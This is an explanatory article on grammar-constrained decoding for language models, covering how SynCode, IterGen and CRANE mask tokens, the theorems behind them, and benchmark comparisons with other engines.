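# Gagandeep Singh's work on grammar-constrained language model output: SynCode, IterGen and CRANE

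## How a grammar can constrain a language model

Constrained decoding makes a language model generate text that obeys a formal rule. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of symbols. Before the model emits each token, a separate program excludes every candidate that would break the rule. If the rule is the grammar of JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, the output never contains a stray comma, because the program excludes any token that would add one. The technique adjusts the model's output probabilities and leaves the model itself unchanged.

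Gagandeep Singh, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works on versions of this technique that come with proofs. Singh previously worked on proving properties of programs and neural networks. The group now aims for systems "with formal guarantees about their behavior and safety", according to Singh's home page, *Gagandeep Singh*. Singh and Sasa Misailovic, also at Illinois, are the senior faculty on the grammar papers, which their students led.

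Shubham Ugare, whose doctorate the two supervised and who is now a research scientist at Meta, led the first two papers. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) showed how to work out the permitted tokens fast enough to do it at every step. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) added a way for a program to delete output that is grammatical but wrong, such as the last column name or sentence, and generate it again. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), on which Debangshu Banerjee and Tarun Suresh share first authorship, let the model reason in free text and applied the grammar only to a marked answer.

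SynCode came out as a preprint in March 2024 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. IterGen appeared at ICLR 2025 and CRANE at ICML 2025, both large machine-learning conferences. The group taught the material at POPL, a programming languages conference, on 12 January 2026. Their tutorial, *Syntactically and Semantically Constraining LLMs with Guarantees using Structured LLM Generation* (Misailovic, Singh and colleagues, 2026), included theory, demonstrations and exercises.

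### Why programs need valid syntax

A person can overlook a missing bracket in a model's answer, but a JSON parser stops with an error, as does a database given malformed SQL or an interpreter given malformed Python. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave models school arithmetic problems and required the answers as JSON objects. With a short prompt describing the format, GPT-4o got 95.7% of the answers right, but none of its responses parsed because it had wrapped every object in the markdown fence that chat windows use to display code. The 0% parse rate overstates the problem, since one line of code would strip the fence, but the developer has to know to add it.

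Newer models mostly do better, though unevenly. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, ran 872 responses per model through a fairly forgiving parser that looks inside code fences. The parser could read all 872 responses from GPT-5.6, 858 from Claude Opus 5 and only 298 from MiniMax-M3. A plain text search found one clear verdict in every MiniMax response, so the responses that failed to parse contained a verdict but were badly formatted.

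Even the perfect score does not guarantee that a system never fails. A system that fails on average once in 290 responses would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing 872 without a failure, and at a million requests a day it would produce about 3,400 broken outputs.

Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) shift probabilities. They can make an invalid token very unlikely but not impossible, and the risk of an error grows with the length of the output. If invalid tokens hold 0.1% of the probability at each of 200 steps, random sampling produces a broken output 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that training a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas (descriptions of which fields a JSON object must have, and of what type) brought it to 93% on the company's benchmark.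 Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

### Masking the next token

At each step the model takes the tokens so far and returns a score *zᵢ* for every token *i* in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

A decoding algorithm then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a length limit.

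A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry *mᵢ* per token, with 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one. Multiplying by the mask sets the forbidden probabilities to zero. What remains no longer adds up to one, so the program divides by the remaining total:

*p′ᵢ* = *mᵢpᵢ* / Σⱼ *mⱼpⱼ*

The SynCode paper has an example that makes this concrete. Ugare and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, for the area of an equilateral triangle with side 2.27, written in a little arithmetic language whose only functions are `math_exp`, `math_sqrt`, `math_sin` and `math_cos`. Left alone, the model wrote calls to `math_area` and `math_side`, which do not exist. Take the moment when the output so far is `math`, and suppose that the vocabulary has just four tokens, with these made-up probabilities:

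| Token | Model's probability | Mask | After masking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_area` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `_sqrt` | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| `_tri` | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `_sin` | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The probabilities of the two remaining tokens sum to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives 0.80 and 0.20. Greedy decoding now picks `_sqrt` instead of `_area`. In the real run, the masked model went on to write `math_sqrt(3)/4 * (2.27) * (2.27)`, the correct formula.

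Masking removes the forbidden tokens but leaves the odds between `_sqrt` and `_sin` at four to one, so it adds no information about which permitted token is better. In this example, the removed tokens held 70% of the model's probability. An output steered that far from what the model would have written may be grammatical but poor.

Programs usually set the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which has the same effect because exp(−∞) is zero and the softmax rescales the rest. Either way, whoever applies the mask needs access to the scores. The SynCode experiments used models with downloadable weights because the interfaces to GPT-4 and Gemini did not give enough access. For a closed model, the provider has to apply the mask, as OpenAI has done since August 2024.

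The mask also has to change from step to step. For example, an opening curly brace can begin a JSON object but is an error halfway through the keyword `true`. The program therefore needs a rule for computing the mask from the partial output, and a grammar can supply that rule.

### Grammars, terminals and valid prefixes

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings belong to a language. In the arithmetic language the rules come to this:

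- an `expr` is a `term`, or an `expr` plus or minus a `term`;
- a `term` is a `factor`, or a `term` times or divided by a `factor`;
- a `factor` is a whole number, a decimal number, an `expr` in brackets, or a function name with an `expr` in brackets after it;
- a function name is one of the four above.

The derivation of `math_sqrt(3) * 2` starts with `expr`, which becomes `term` and then `term * factor`. The left-hand `term` becomes a `factor` and then a function name with a bracketed `expr`, which eventually becomes the number 3. The right-hand `factor` becomes the number 2. "Context-free" means that a rule for a name like `expr` applies regardless of what surrounds the name.

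Because an `expr` can contain a bracketed `expr`, brackets can nest to any depth. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open brackets, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for preferring context-free grammars for schemas that refer to themselves.

The rules rewrite names such as `expr`, which are called nonterminals. Rewriting stops at terminals, which are the brackets, the operators, the four function names, and the two kinds of number, INT and FLOAT. A terminal may cover many strings, so a regular expression, a compact pattern for text, describes each terminal. The pattern for INT is `[0-9]+`, which matches one or more digits. The pattern for FLOAT matches one or more digits, a decimal point, and one or more digits.

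A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, does the recognising. Formally it consists of a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that takes a state and a character to the next state, a start state *q*₀ and a set *F* of accept states. It reads a string character by character and accepts if it finishes in *F*. The DFA for FLOAT can have a start state and three more:

1. A digit leads from *q*₀ to *q*₁, and further digits stay there.
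2. A point leads from *q*₁ to *q*₂.
3. A digit leads from *q*₂ to *q*₃, the accept state, and further digits stay there.

Any other character leads to a dead state, which the automaton cannot leave. After reading `2.` the automaton is in *q*₂. The string is not yet a decimal number, but some continuation would make it one, so SynCode calls *q*₂ a live state.

The same distinction between finished and still finishable applies to the whole output. Almost nothing a model has written partway through an expression is itself a valid expression. `math_sin(30` has an open bracket. A filter that demanded valid output at every step would reject it and never get anywhere. The right test is whether the text is a valid prefix, meaning that somebody could complete it. With *L*(*G*) for the set of strings that grammar *G* allows, the set of valid prefixes is

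*Lₚ*(*G*) = { *w*₁ : there is a *w*₂ such that *w*₁*w*₂ is in *L*(*G*) }

where *w*₂ may be empty. `math_sin(30` is in this set, and so is `math_sin(30) + math`. `math_area` is not, since nothing added to its end can repair it.

Suppose the mask permits a token only if the text with that token appended is still in *Lₚ*(*G*). The empty string is a valid prefix of any non-empty language, and each permitted token keeps the text a valid prefix, so by induction the output is a valid prefix at every step. By definition, a valid prefix has at least one correct completion. The model can therefore always reach a valid output, provided its vocabulary can spell that completion, and a vocabulary that includes every single character can. If the mask also permits the end-of-sequence token only when the text is a complete string of *L*(*G*), then any output that ends with that token is valid.

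Restricting a model to valid prefixes does not force its output to end. The model could keep opening brackets forever, and every prefix would still be valid. Ugare and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover termination, and OpenAI lists an output that reaches its length limit among the ways its own guarantee can fail.

### Tokens that do not line up with the grammar

The argument above depends on a program being able to identify the tokens that keep the text a valid prefix. Identifying them is the hard part, because the grammar is defined in terms of terminals, while the model emits tokens. A model's developers fix its vocabulary before training, mostly based on which strings are common in text, without a particular grammar in mind. The mismatch between tokens and terminals is called token misalignment.

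Sometimes a terminal takes several tokens, as when `math` and `_sqrt` together make up `math_sqrt`. A token can also cross the boundary between terminals. If the output so far is `math_sqrt(3) * (2`, adding the token `.5)` turns the whole number 2 into the decimal 2.5 and then closes the bracket. That single token completes one terminal, changes its type, and supplies the next. A terminal's type can also change in Python, where `ret` looks like a variable name until the token `urn` makes it the keyword `return`. A token can even contain only part of a character. As *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), another paper from the group, explains, modern tokenizers typically split up the bytes in which a computer stores text, and a letter such as é takes two bytes in the usual encoding.

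A language model's tokens do not line up with a grammar's terminals, so a program cannot just look up which terminals may come next and allow the tokens with the same names. It has to work out how each token's characters would divide among the terminals. Appending every token in turn and parsing the result would take 25 million checks for a 500-token output with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. SynCode does most of this work in advance and stores the results in a table called the DFA mask store. IterGen has to handle the same mismatch when it deletes output, because the last column name may be one token or four.

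Others had already built such filters. PICARD (2021) ran an incremental parser alongside the model, Synchromesh (2022) added rules about scope and types, and Outlines (2023) compiled patterns and schemas into finite-state machines. The general toolkits Guidance and llama.cpp also offered constrained generation. Ugare and colleagues argued that existing grammar-guided methods either let syntax errors through or slowed generation down.

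### Two positions on how much to constrain

One position is to enforce the grammar at every token. If the mask removes only tokens that could never lead to valid output, every valid answer remains reachable, and the next program can parse the output. The content may also improve. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as filling in a JSON record from a receipt. Constraints brought every model to 100% valid output, and the content score of the weakest, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, rose from 0.771 to as much as 0.986.

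The other position is to constrain less, because strict constraints can reduce accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues built on a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that format restrictions can lower the share of correct answers, which Tam's group attributed to weaker reasoning. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) pooled results from three small models and found that a strict schema raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The loss came from the two Qwen models. The schema raised the accuracy of the third model, SmolLM2, because it had done so badly when only a prompt asked for JSON.

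The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Most of Chavan's tasks require a model to put information into the right fields. Several of Ray's require it to work something out, but the schema left room only for the answer.

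## The case for enforcing a grammar at every token: SynCode

SynCode applies a mask at every token of the output. To do this quickly, it reduces the text so far to a few facts and uses them to look up precomputed masks.

### From partial output to accept sequences

Suppose the model has written `math_sqrt(3) * (2` in the arithmetic language above. A lexer, the program that cuts text into terminals, splits this into `math_sqrt`, `(`, `3`, `)`, `*`, `(` and `2`. Only the final `2` can still change type, because the model could add `.5` and make it a FLOAT. SynCode sets this last piece aside as the remainder and treats the rest as fixed. If the output ended in `2.` instead, the remainder would be `2.`, even though that is not yet a valid number.

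The split relies on a lexer that looks only one character ahead and never revises an earlier token boundary. Such a lexer doesn't work for every language. In Java, it reads the end of `List<List<T>>` as the right-shift operator `>>` instead of two closing brackets.

An LR parser then reads the fixed pieces from left to right, keeping a stack of the constructs that it has started but not finished, such as open brackets. Its table shows which terminals may come next in each state. From these, SynCode builds accept sequences, which are short sequences of terminals that the grammar allows after the fixed part. In the example they come from two possibilities:

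- The `2` may stay an INT. An operator or a closing bracket must then follow, which gives five sequences of two terminals: INT and then `+`, `-`, `*`, `/` or `)`.
- The `2` may be the start of something else. After `* (` the grammar also allows a FLOAT, an opening bracket or one of the four function names, which gives six sequences of one terminal.

SynCode saves the parser's state after each piece, so it does not have to parse the whole output again at every step. Ugare and colleagues found that this made generation nine times faster for Python outputs of up to 300 tokens.

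### The DFA mask store

For each accept sequence, SynCode runs the automaton of the first terminal over the remainder. On `2`, the INT automaton reaches its accept state and the FLOAT automaton reaches the live state *q*₁. The automata for the opening bracket and the function names reach dead states, so SynCode drops the five sequences that start with those terminals and keeps the other six.

SynCode now needs the tokens whose characters could continue from each of these states. The paper defines a function, dmatch(*t*, *q*, Λ), for a token *t*, an automaton state *q* and a list Λ of terminals still to come. It is true if any of these conditions holds:

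1. The automaton is in a live state after reading the whole token.
2. Λ is empty, and the automaton reaches an accept state with some of the token left over.
3. The automaton reaches an accept state at some point, possibly before reading anything, and the rest of the token satisfies dmatch from the start state of the next terminal in Λ.

None of these conditions mentions the earlier output, which matters only through the state *q*. SynCode can therefore evaluate dmatch before generation starts, for every token, state and short list of terminals, and save the results as masks. The resulting table is the DFA mask store:

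*M*_α : *Q* × Γ^α → {0,1}^|*V*|

Here *Q* contains the states of all the terminals' automata, Γ is the set of terminals, *V* is the vocabulary and α is the number of terminals of lookahead. During generation, SynCode looks up one mask for each remaining accept sequence and takes their union, permitting a token if at least one mask permits it. In the example, five candidate tokens come out like this:

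| Token | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `7` | Permitted | `27` is still an INT |
| `.` | Permitted | The FLOAT automaton moves to *q*₂, a live state |
| `)` | Permitted | The INT is complete and a closing bracket may follow |
| `(` | Removed | No remaining sequence has an opening bracket after a number |
| `_area` | Removed | No remaining sequence has an underscore after a number |

At each step, SynCode makes a small parser update, scans a remainder that is usually a few characters long, and does a handful of lookups. Ugare and colleagues counted fewer than ten accept sequences on average, and a graphics processor can combine the masks quickly. SynCode added about 4 to 7 milliseconds per token when three Llama models wrote SQL, calculated by dividing the reported times by the token counts.

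Building the store takes the most computation. With one terminal of lookahead, the work grows as O(|*Q*||*V*||Γ|), because SynCode considers every combination of state, token and terminal. For Python and Go, this took about 6 to 10 minutes and 1 to 2 GB of memory. JSON, with 12 terminals, took under two minutes. A user builds the store once for each pair of grammar and vocabulary.

Those figures are for vocabularies of 32,000 to about 51,000 tokens, and later models have larger ones. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) measured 46 minutes for Python with Llama 3's 128,256 tokens and 54 minutes with Qwen-2's 151,665.

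### How an extra bracket gets through

In the example, the mask wrongly permits the token `))`, even though only one bracket is open. The match comes from the accept sequence INT, `)`. The INT automaton is already in its accept state after the `2`, so condition 3 passes the whole token to the closing bracket's automaton, with Λ empty. The first `)` takes that automaton to its accept state. One character is left over and no terminals remain in Λ, so condition 2 makes dmatch true without checking the second `)`.

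If the model picked `))`, the parser would hit an error at the next step. According to the published pseudocode, the stray bracket would then become the remainder, and the mask would be empty because no accept sequence could start with that bracket.

Ugare and colleagues accepted this imprecision in order to protect valid tokens. Their two main theorems both assume that the output so far is a valid prefix and that SynCode uses all accept sequences of some length *d*:

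- **Theorem 1 (soundness).** For any *d* of at least 1, if adding a token gives another valid prefix, the mask permits that token.
- **Theorem 2 (completeness).** If *d* is greater than the length of every token in the vocabulary, in characters, then every token that the mask permits gives another valid prefix.

Here "sound" means that the mask never removes a good token, and "complete" means that it removes every bad one. A logician might expect the reverse, since a sound proof system never proves anything false, and Arjmandi (2026) does use the words that way in *GRID*, a system for generating SQL.

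Theorem 2 holds because every terminal has at least one character, so a token cannot run past the end of a sequence with more terminals than the token has characters. In practice, sequences that long would require storing too many masks. The Python grammar has 94 terminals, so even if the longest token had only four characters, the accept sequences would need five terminals, and the store would need 94⁴, or about 78 million, masks for each automaton state.

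SynCode's implementation uses accept sequences of length 1 or 2, which makes it sound but incomplete. The earlier argument that every step leaves a valid prefix requires a complete mask, so it does not strictly apply to this implementation. Finished outputs are still valid because SynCode permits the end-of-sequence token only after a complete string of the grammar, but neither theorem guarantees that the model will finish.

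### Tests on JSON, SQL and code

The tests used downloadable models because SynCode needs access to token scores. All were small models from 2024 or earlier, with at most about seven billion parameters.

The JSON test had 100 problems, each with a schema and a request to fill it in. SynCode enforced the general grammar of JSON but not the schema. Llama-2-7B-chat made 98 syntax errors without SynCode and none with it, and the share of outputs that matched their schema rose from 2% to 66%. Many of the original failures came from text the model wrote around the JSON. When the prompt asked for JSON only, the unconstrained model made 41 syntax errors and matched the schema 58% of the time. SynCode still raised that share to 84%, a gain of 26 percentage points compared with 64 under the first prompt. The remaining failures had missing fields, extra fields or values of the wrong type.

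For SQL the team used Spider, a set of 1,034 questions about databases. They measured how many queries ran and how many returned the right answer:

| Model | Ran, unconstrained | Ran, SynCode | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, SynCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32.6% | 41.6% | 20.4% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.1% | 59.0% | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.4% | 81.4% | 28.6% | 34.9% |
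| Gemma2-2B-it, query extracted | 77.6% | 78.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |

Gemma wrapped its queries in code fences, so none of them ran without extraction. Once a simple pattern match extracted the queries, SynCode added less than one point of accuracy. But it cut the average time from 9.9 seconds to 5.9 by stopping the model from writing anything besides the query.

The third test asked three models to complete Python and Go functions. Without constraints, they made syntax errors in 6% of the Python programs and 25% of the Go programs. SynCode removed 96.07% of these errors on average. The remaining errors all came from programs that reached the token limit before they were finished, so the mask's incompleteness does not seem to have mattered here.

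Arjmandi's GRID handles the token limit by tracking how many tokens the shortest valid ending would need and writing that ending before the limit is reached. To do this, GRID must control the generation loop. When it can only supply masks to another program, an output may still be cut short.

Enforcing valid syntax barely improved functional correctness. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests, LLaMA-7B's pass@1 (the share of single attempts that pass) in Python rose from 11.2% to 11.5%. In Go, SynCode cut the number of WizardCoder-1B programs with syntax errors from 1,031 to 50, out of roughly 3,200. Pass@1 rose only from 9.3% to 9.5%, so nearly all the programs spared from syntax errors still failed their tests.

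### Independent evidence on grammar constraints

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, repeated most of these tests with their own engine, PSC, and three newer models of up to about one billion parameters. Two correct engines with the same grammar should produce the same masks, so this tests grammar constraints in general. The gains were mostly small. HumanEval pass@1 in Go did not change for any model, and Spider accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

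Their JSON test is more informative because they stripped code fences from the unconstrained outputs and required an exact match with the reference answer. The general JSON grammar added at most 1 point. A grammar built from each problem's schema added 3 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 13 for Llama 3.2 1B and 28 for Gemma 3 270M. For these models, most of the benefit came from specifying which fields to fill in.

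Constraints help more when the model hardly knows the language. In *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks*, Netz, Reimer and Rumpe (2024) asked models for software class diagrams in a notation built with MontiCore, a toolkit for designing small languages. They constrained the output with Guidance, not SynCode. With Llama 3, the share of diagrams that a parser could read rose from 46.52% to 92.63%, but the average time rose from 5.71 to 74.09 seconds. Most of the remaining failures may be due to the translated grammar, which did not yet support some keywords, rather than to masking itself. GPT-4o, which they could not constrain because it is closed, reached 76% on the first 100 tasks. They suggested using SynCode's precomputation to reduce the delay.

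The benefit also seems to shrink as models improve. On Spider, Arjmandi found that masking added 13 points of accuracy for a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only about one point at 7 billion. The 13-point gain is far above the 0.1 points that Li and colleagues measured for a model of the same size. One likely reason is that GRID also restricts table and column names to those in the database, which a general SQL grammar cannot do.

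### Where the implementation falls short of the theorem

Under Theorem 1, SynCode should never remove a valid token. To check this, Park and colleagues wrote five programs in each of three programming languages and fed them to the engines token by token, recording the mask at each step. SynCode removed valid tokens in Go with all three vocabularies they tried. A programming error is a more likely cause than the short lookahead they suspected, because Theorem 1 holds for any lookahead. Li and colleagues left SynCode out of their comparison because it rejected the correct next token too often. They guessed that the cause was how its code handles unlexed characters.

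SynCode's original tests counted syntax errors, so they could hardly have exposed this problem. If a mask removes a valid token, the model picks another permitted one and the output can still be grammatical. Replaying known programs reveals the fault.

The guarantee also depends on the grammar being correct. Li and colleagues found that SynCode's SQL grammar could not parse the NOT operator in Boolean expressions, so SynCode could not generate some valid queries. The JSON grammar printed in the SynCode paper defines a string as two quotation marks with any characters except a quotation mark between them, so it rules out escaped quotation marks, which JSON allows. It also accepts numbers such as `+5` and `.5`, which JSON forbids, so a strict JSON parser can reject output that follows the grammar.

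### Newer engines and current practice

Park and colleagues built GreatGramma, an engine that stores only those sequences of terminals that some token can produce. On average, it prepared a grammar 17.71 times faster than SynCode and computed masks 2.73 times faster. The next table gives times for SynCode's Java grammar with Llama 3's vocabulary. The two groups used different machines, but GreatGramma's times were similar in both tests, so a rough comparison is possible.

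| Engine | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynCode | 38 minutes | 49 ms | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 25 ms | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | not reported | 21 ms | Li and colleagues |
| XGrammar | not reported | 310 ms | Li and colleagues |
| llguidance | not reported | 1.4 ms | Li and colleagues |
| PSC | 7.8 minutes | 0.0024 ms | Li and colleagues |

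PSC extends SynCode's strategy by working out in advance exactly which parser stacks allow each token. It therefore avoids SynCode's mistake with `))` and needs only one pass over the stack at each step. However, large grammars require a lot of preparation. SQL took 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory with Llama 3's vocabulary. A typical JSON schema took about half a minute.

Recent work mostly uses or is compared with XGrammar and llguidance, the engine behind current versions of Guidance. According to *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), llguidance and the second version of XGrammar both use Earley parsers, which can handle any context-free grammar. They do more work during generation and less beforehand, which suits applications where each request may use a new schema. Arjmandi reports that Outlines, which once had its own grammar engine, now passes grammars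 to llguidance by default. So these tools still typically mask at every token, but a large precomputed table like SynCode's is no longer standard.

Which of the two engines is faster depends on the task. Llguidance was much faster on Java. When the output had to come from a list of 10,000 permitted strings, *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) found that llguidance prepared the list faster than XGrammar (24 milliseconds versus 239) but took longer to compute each mask (141 microseconds versus 5.9).

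The newer engines can still fail on large grammars. In Li and colleagues' test, llguidance rejected SynCode's Go grammar as too complex. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026), a study of generating small programs from specifications, llguidance failed to compile about half of the grammars once they included the full limits on program size.

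## The objection that constraints weaken reasoning, and CRANE's answer

Even a fast engine with a correct grammar can lower accuracy if the grammar leaves the model no room to work out its answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported drops in accuracy large enough to make this a serious objection, and Banerjee and colleagues designed CRANE in response.

### What Tam and colleagues measured

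The reasoning tests included GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Tam and colleagues compared plain text with JSON requested in the prompt and with JSON mode, which masks any token that would make the JSON invalid. They averaged results over nine versions of the prompts so that no single wording would decide the outcome. A second language model extracted the final answers, so an oddly formatted answer could still count as correct.

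| Model and task | Plain text | JSON by prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

A developer who switched GPT-3.5 from plain text to JSON mode would have gained parseable output and lost 47 points on school arithmetic.

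However, much of the loss in accuracy came from the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues themselves reported that on Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. JSON mode enforces JSON syntax but not field order. They also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer interface, which enforces a full schema, and the gap nearly closed. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% in plain text, and 86.1% on Last Letter, against 83.1% in plain text.

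The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-3.5's GSM8K score rose from 49.3% to 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini's accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Earlier comparisons may therefore have mixed the effect of format with the effects of other differences between the prompts.

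### Why a grammar of short answers limits a model

Banerjee and colleagues wanted an explanation that would hold for any model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. It can do more steps by writing more tokens, but a grammar that permits only short answers prevents this.

The formal version uses TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve within certain limits on size and depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1 or, in another version, if at most *k* are. As the input length *n* grows, the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, and the depth (the longest path through the circuit) must stay constant. The proof also requires uniformity, meaning that one program with very little memory can write out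 the circuit for every input length.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit of this kind, with some constant depth *C*, can reproduce the computation behind a single token.
2. If the grammar allows only finitely many answers, the longest has some fixed number of tokens *N*. The mask adds only a multiplication by a list of fixed size.
3. Stacking the circuits for *N* tokens gives a circuit of depth *N* × *C*, which is still constant. A model under such a grammar can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

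Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links has a path from one given point to another. The answer is yes or no, so a strict grammar allows only one token of output. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory that grows logarithmically with the size of the input. If reachability were in TC⁰, then TC⁰ and NL would be equal, which complexity theorists widely believe is false. Unless they are equal, no model of this kind can solve reachability in general under that grammar.

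The bound comes from the short output. An unconstrained model that chose to reply in one word would face it too.

Banerjee and colleagues restore the lost power by adding a reasoning part, *R*, in front of the answer grammar *G*:

*G*ₐ → *R* *G*

For any Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), CRANE constructs a grammar *R* in which each token records the machine's state, the symbols it is reading and the moves it makes in one step. Building on another result by Merrill and Sabharwal, CRANE shows that some fixed-depth model can write out *t*(*n*) steps in *t*(*n*) tokens and then give the machine's answer, where *t*(*n*) is a polynomial. This is enough for reachability, which an ordinary search solves in polynomial time. The model's output already follows *G*ₐ, so a sound mask leaves it unchanged.

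The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and numerical precision that grows as log *n*. The second result shows that a suitable model exists for each Turing machine, but not that a trained model will behave this way. Both results concern inputs of unlimited length, so neither can be used to predict a model's score on school word problems.

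The first result also covers only finite sets of answers, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. Neither of their benchmarks meets that condition, because the arithmetic grammar lets brackets nest to any depth and the logic grammar allows comments of any length. So although the theory is a reason to try CRANE, it cannot explain CRANE's scores.

### How CRANE switches the grammar on and off

Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026) proved in *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* that the formula *R* *G* cannot be implemented simply by letting *R* be any text and giving the combined grammar to an ordinary engine. Any text could be the beginning of a longer reasoning part, so every token remains permitted at every step, and the grammar controls only when the model may stop. In their early trials, a model that had not given its answer in the right format always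 kept writing until it reached the token limit.

CRANE instead uses a pair of delimiters, which are `<<` and `>>` in the arithmetic tests. The prompt tells the model to put every expression between them and includes worked examples. CRANE then works like this:

1. It starts with no mask and checks the new text after each token for `<<`.
2. Once `<<` appears, it masks every token according to the grammar.
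3. When the model closes the expression with `>>`, it removes the mask and goes back to checking.

The model can therefore write several constrained expressions in the course of its reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about hiring a vehicle. The customer gets some hours free, pays a set price for the first paid hour, and pays a multiple of that price for each later hour. The answer must be a formula in the problem's variables, and CRANE produced a correct one. With *h* for the length of the hire in hours, *f* for the free hours, *c* for the price of the first paid hour and *m* for the multiple, it amounts to:

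*c* + (*h* − *f* − 1) × *m* × *c*

Suppose the hire lasts five hours, two of them free, at $10 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later one. The correct formula gives 10 + 2 × 2 × 10 = $50. With the grammar on from the start and no reasoning, the model wrote a valid formula that gives $90, because it charges for the free hours and counts some paid hours twice.

When the model reasoned without a grammar, it got the structure right but wrote `.total_seconds()`, a Python call that the arithmetic grammar does not include. CRANE avoided this error, though the mask may not be the only reason. The two printed solutions already differ before the first `<<`, when no mask was active and greedy decoding should have produced identical text.

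If the model never writes `<<`, CRANE never enforces the grammar. The model may also open an expression and reach the token limit before closing it. CRANE therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a grammar that applies from the first token.

### Results on word problems and logic

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school word problems with variables in place of names and numbers. Banerjee and colleagues used IterGen as the constraint engine and a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. The table gives the share of correct formulas:

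| Model | No reasoning, unconstrained | No reasoning, constrained | Reasoning, unconstrained | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36% | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
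| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29% | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

CRANE beat unconstrained reasoning by 2 to 10 points, and between 88% and 100% of its answers parsed.

The constrained baseline scores poorly partly because its prompt asked for the formula alone. The fair comparison is with the first column, where the model did not reason either. Compared with that column, the mask added 1.3 points on average and lowered only one model's score, by a point. So on this benchmark the models did worse when they skipped the reasoning, with or without a mask, and the mask itself did not weaken them.

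Banerjee and colleagues do not state the number of problems or report significance tests, but every percentage is a whole number, which fits a set of 100. With 100 problems, a gain of five points or less cannot be significant at the usual 5% level, even if CRANE solved every problem that unconstrained reasoning solved. Six of the nine models gained no more than that, so their gains would not be significant on their own. But all nine differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times if the results were independent. They are not fully independent, since the models answered the same problems and several are related. The evidence favours a real improvement, but its size for any one model is uncertain.

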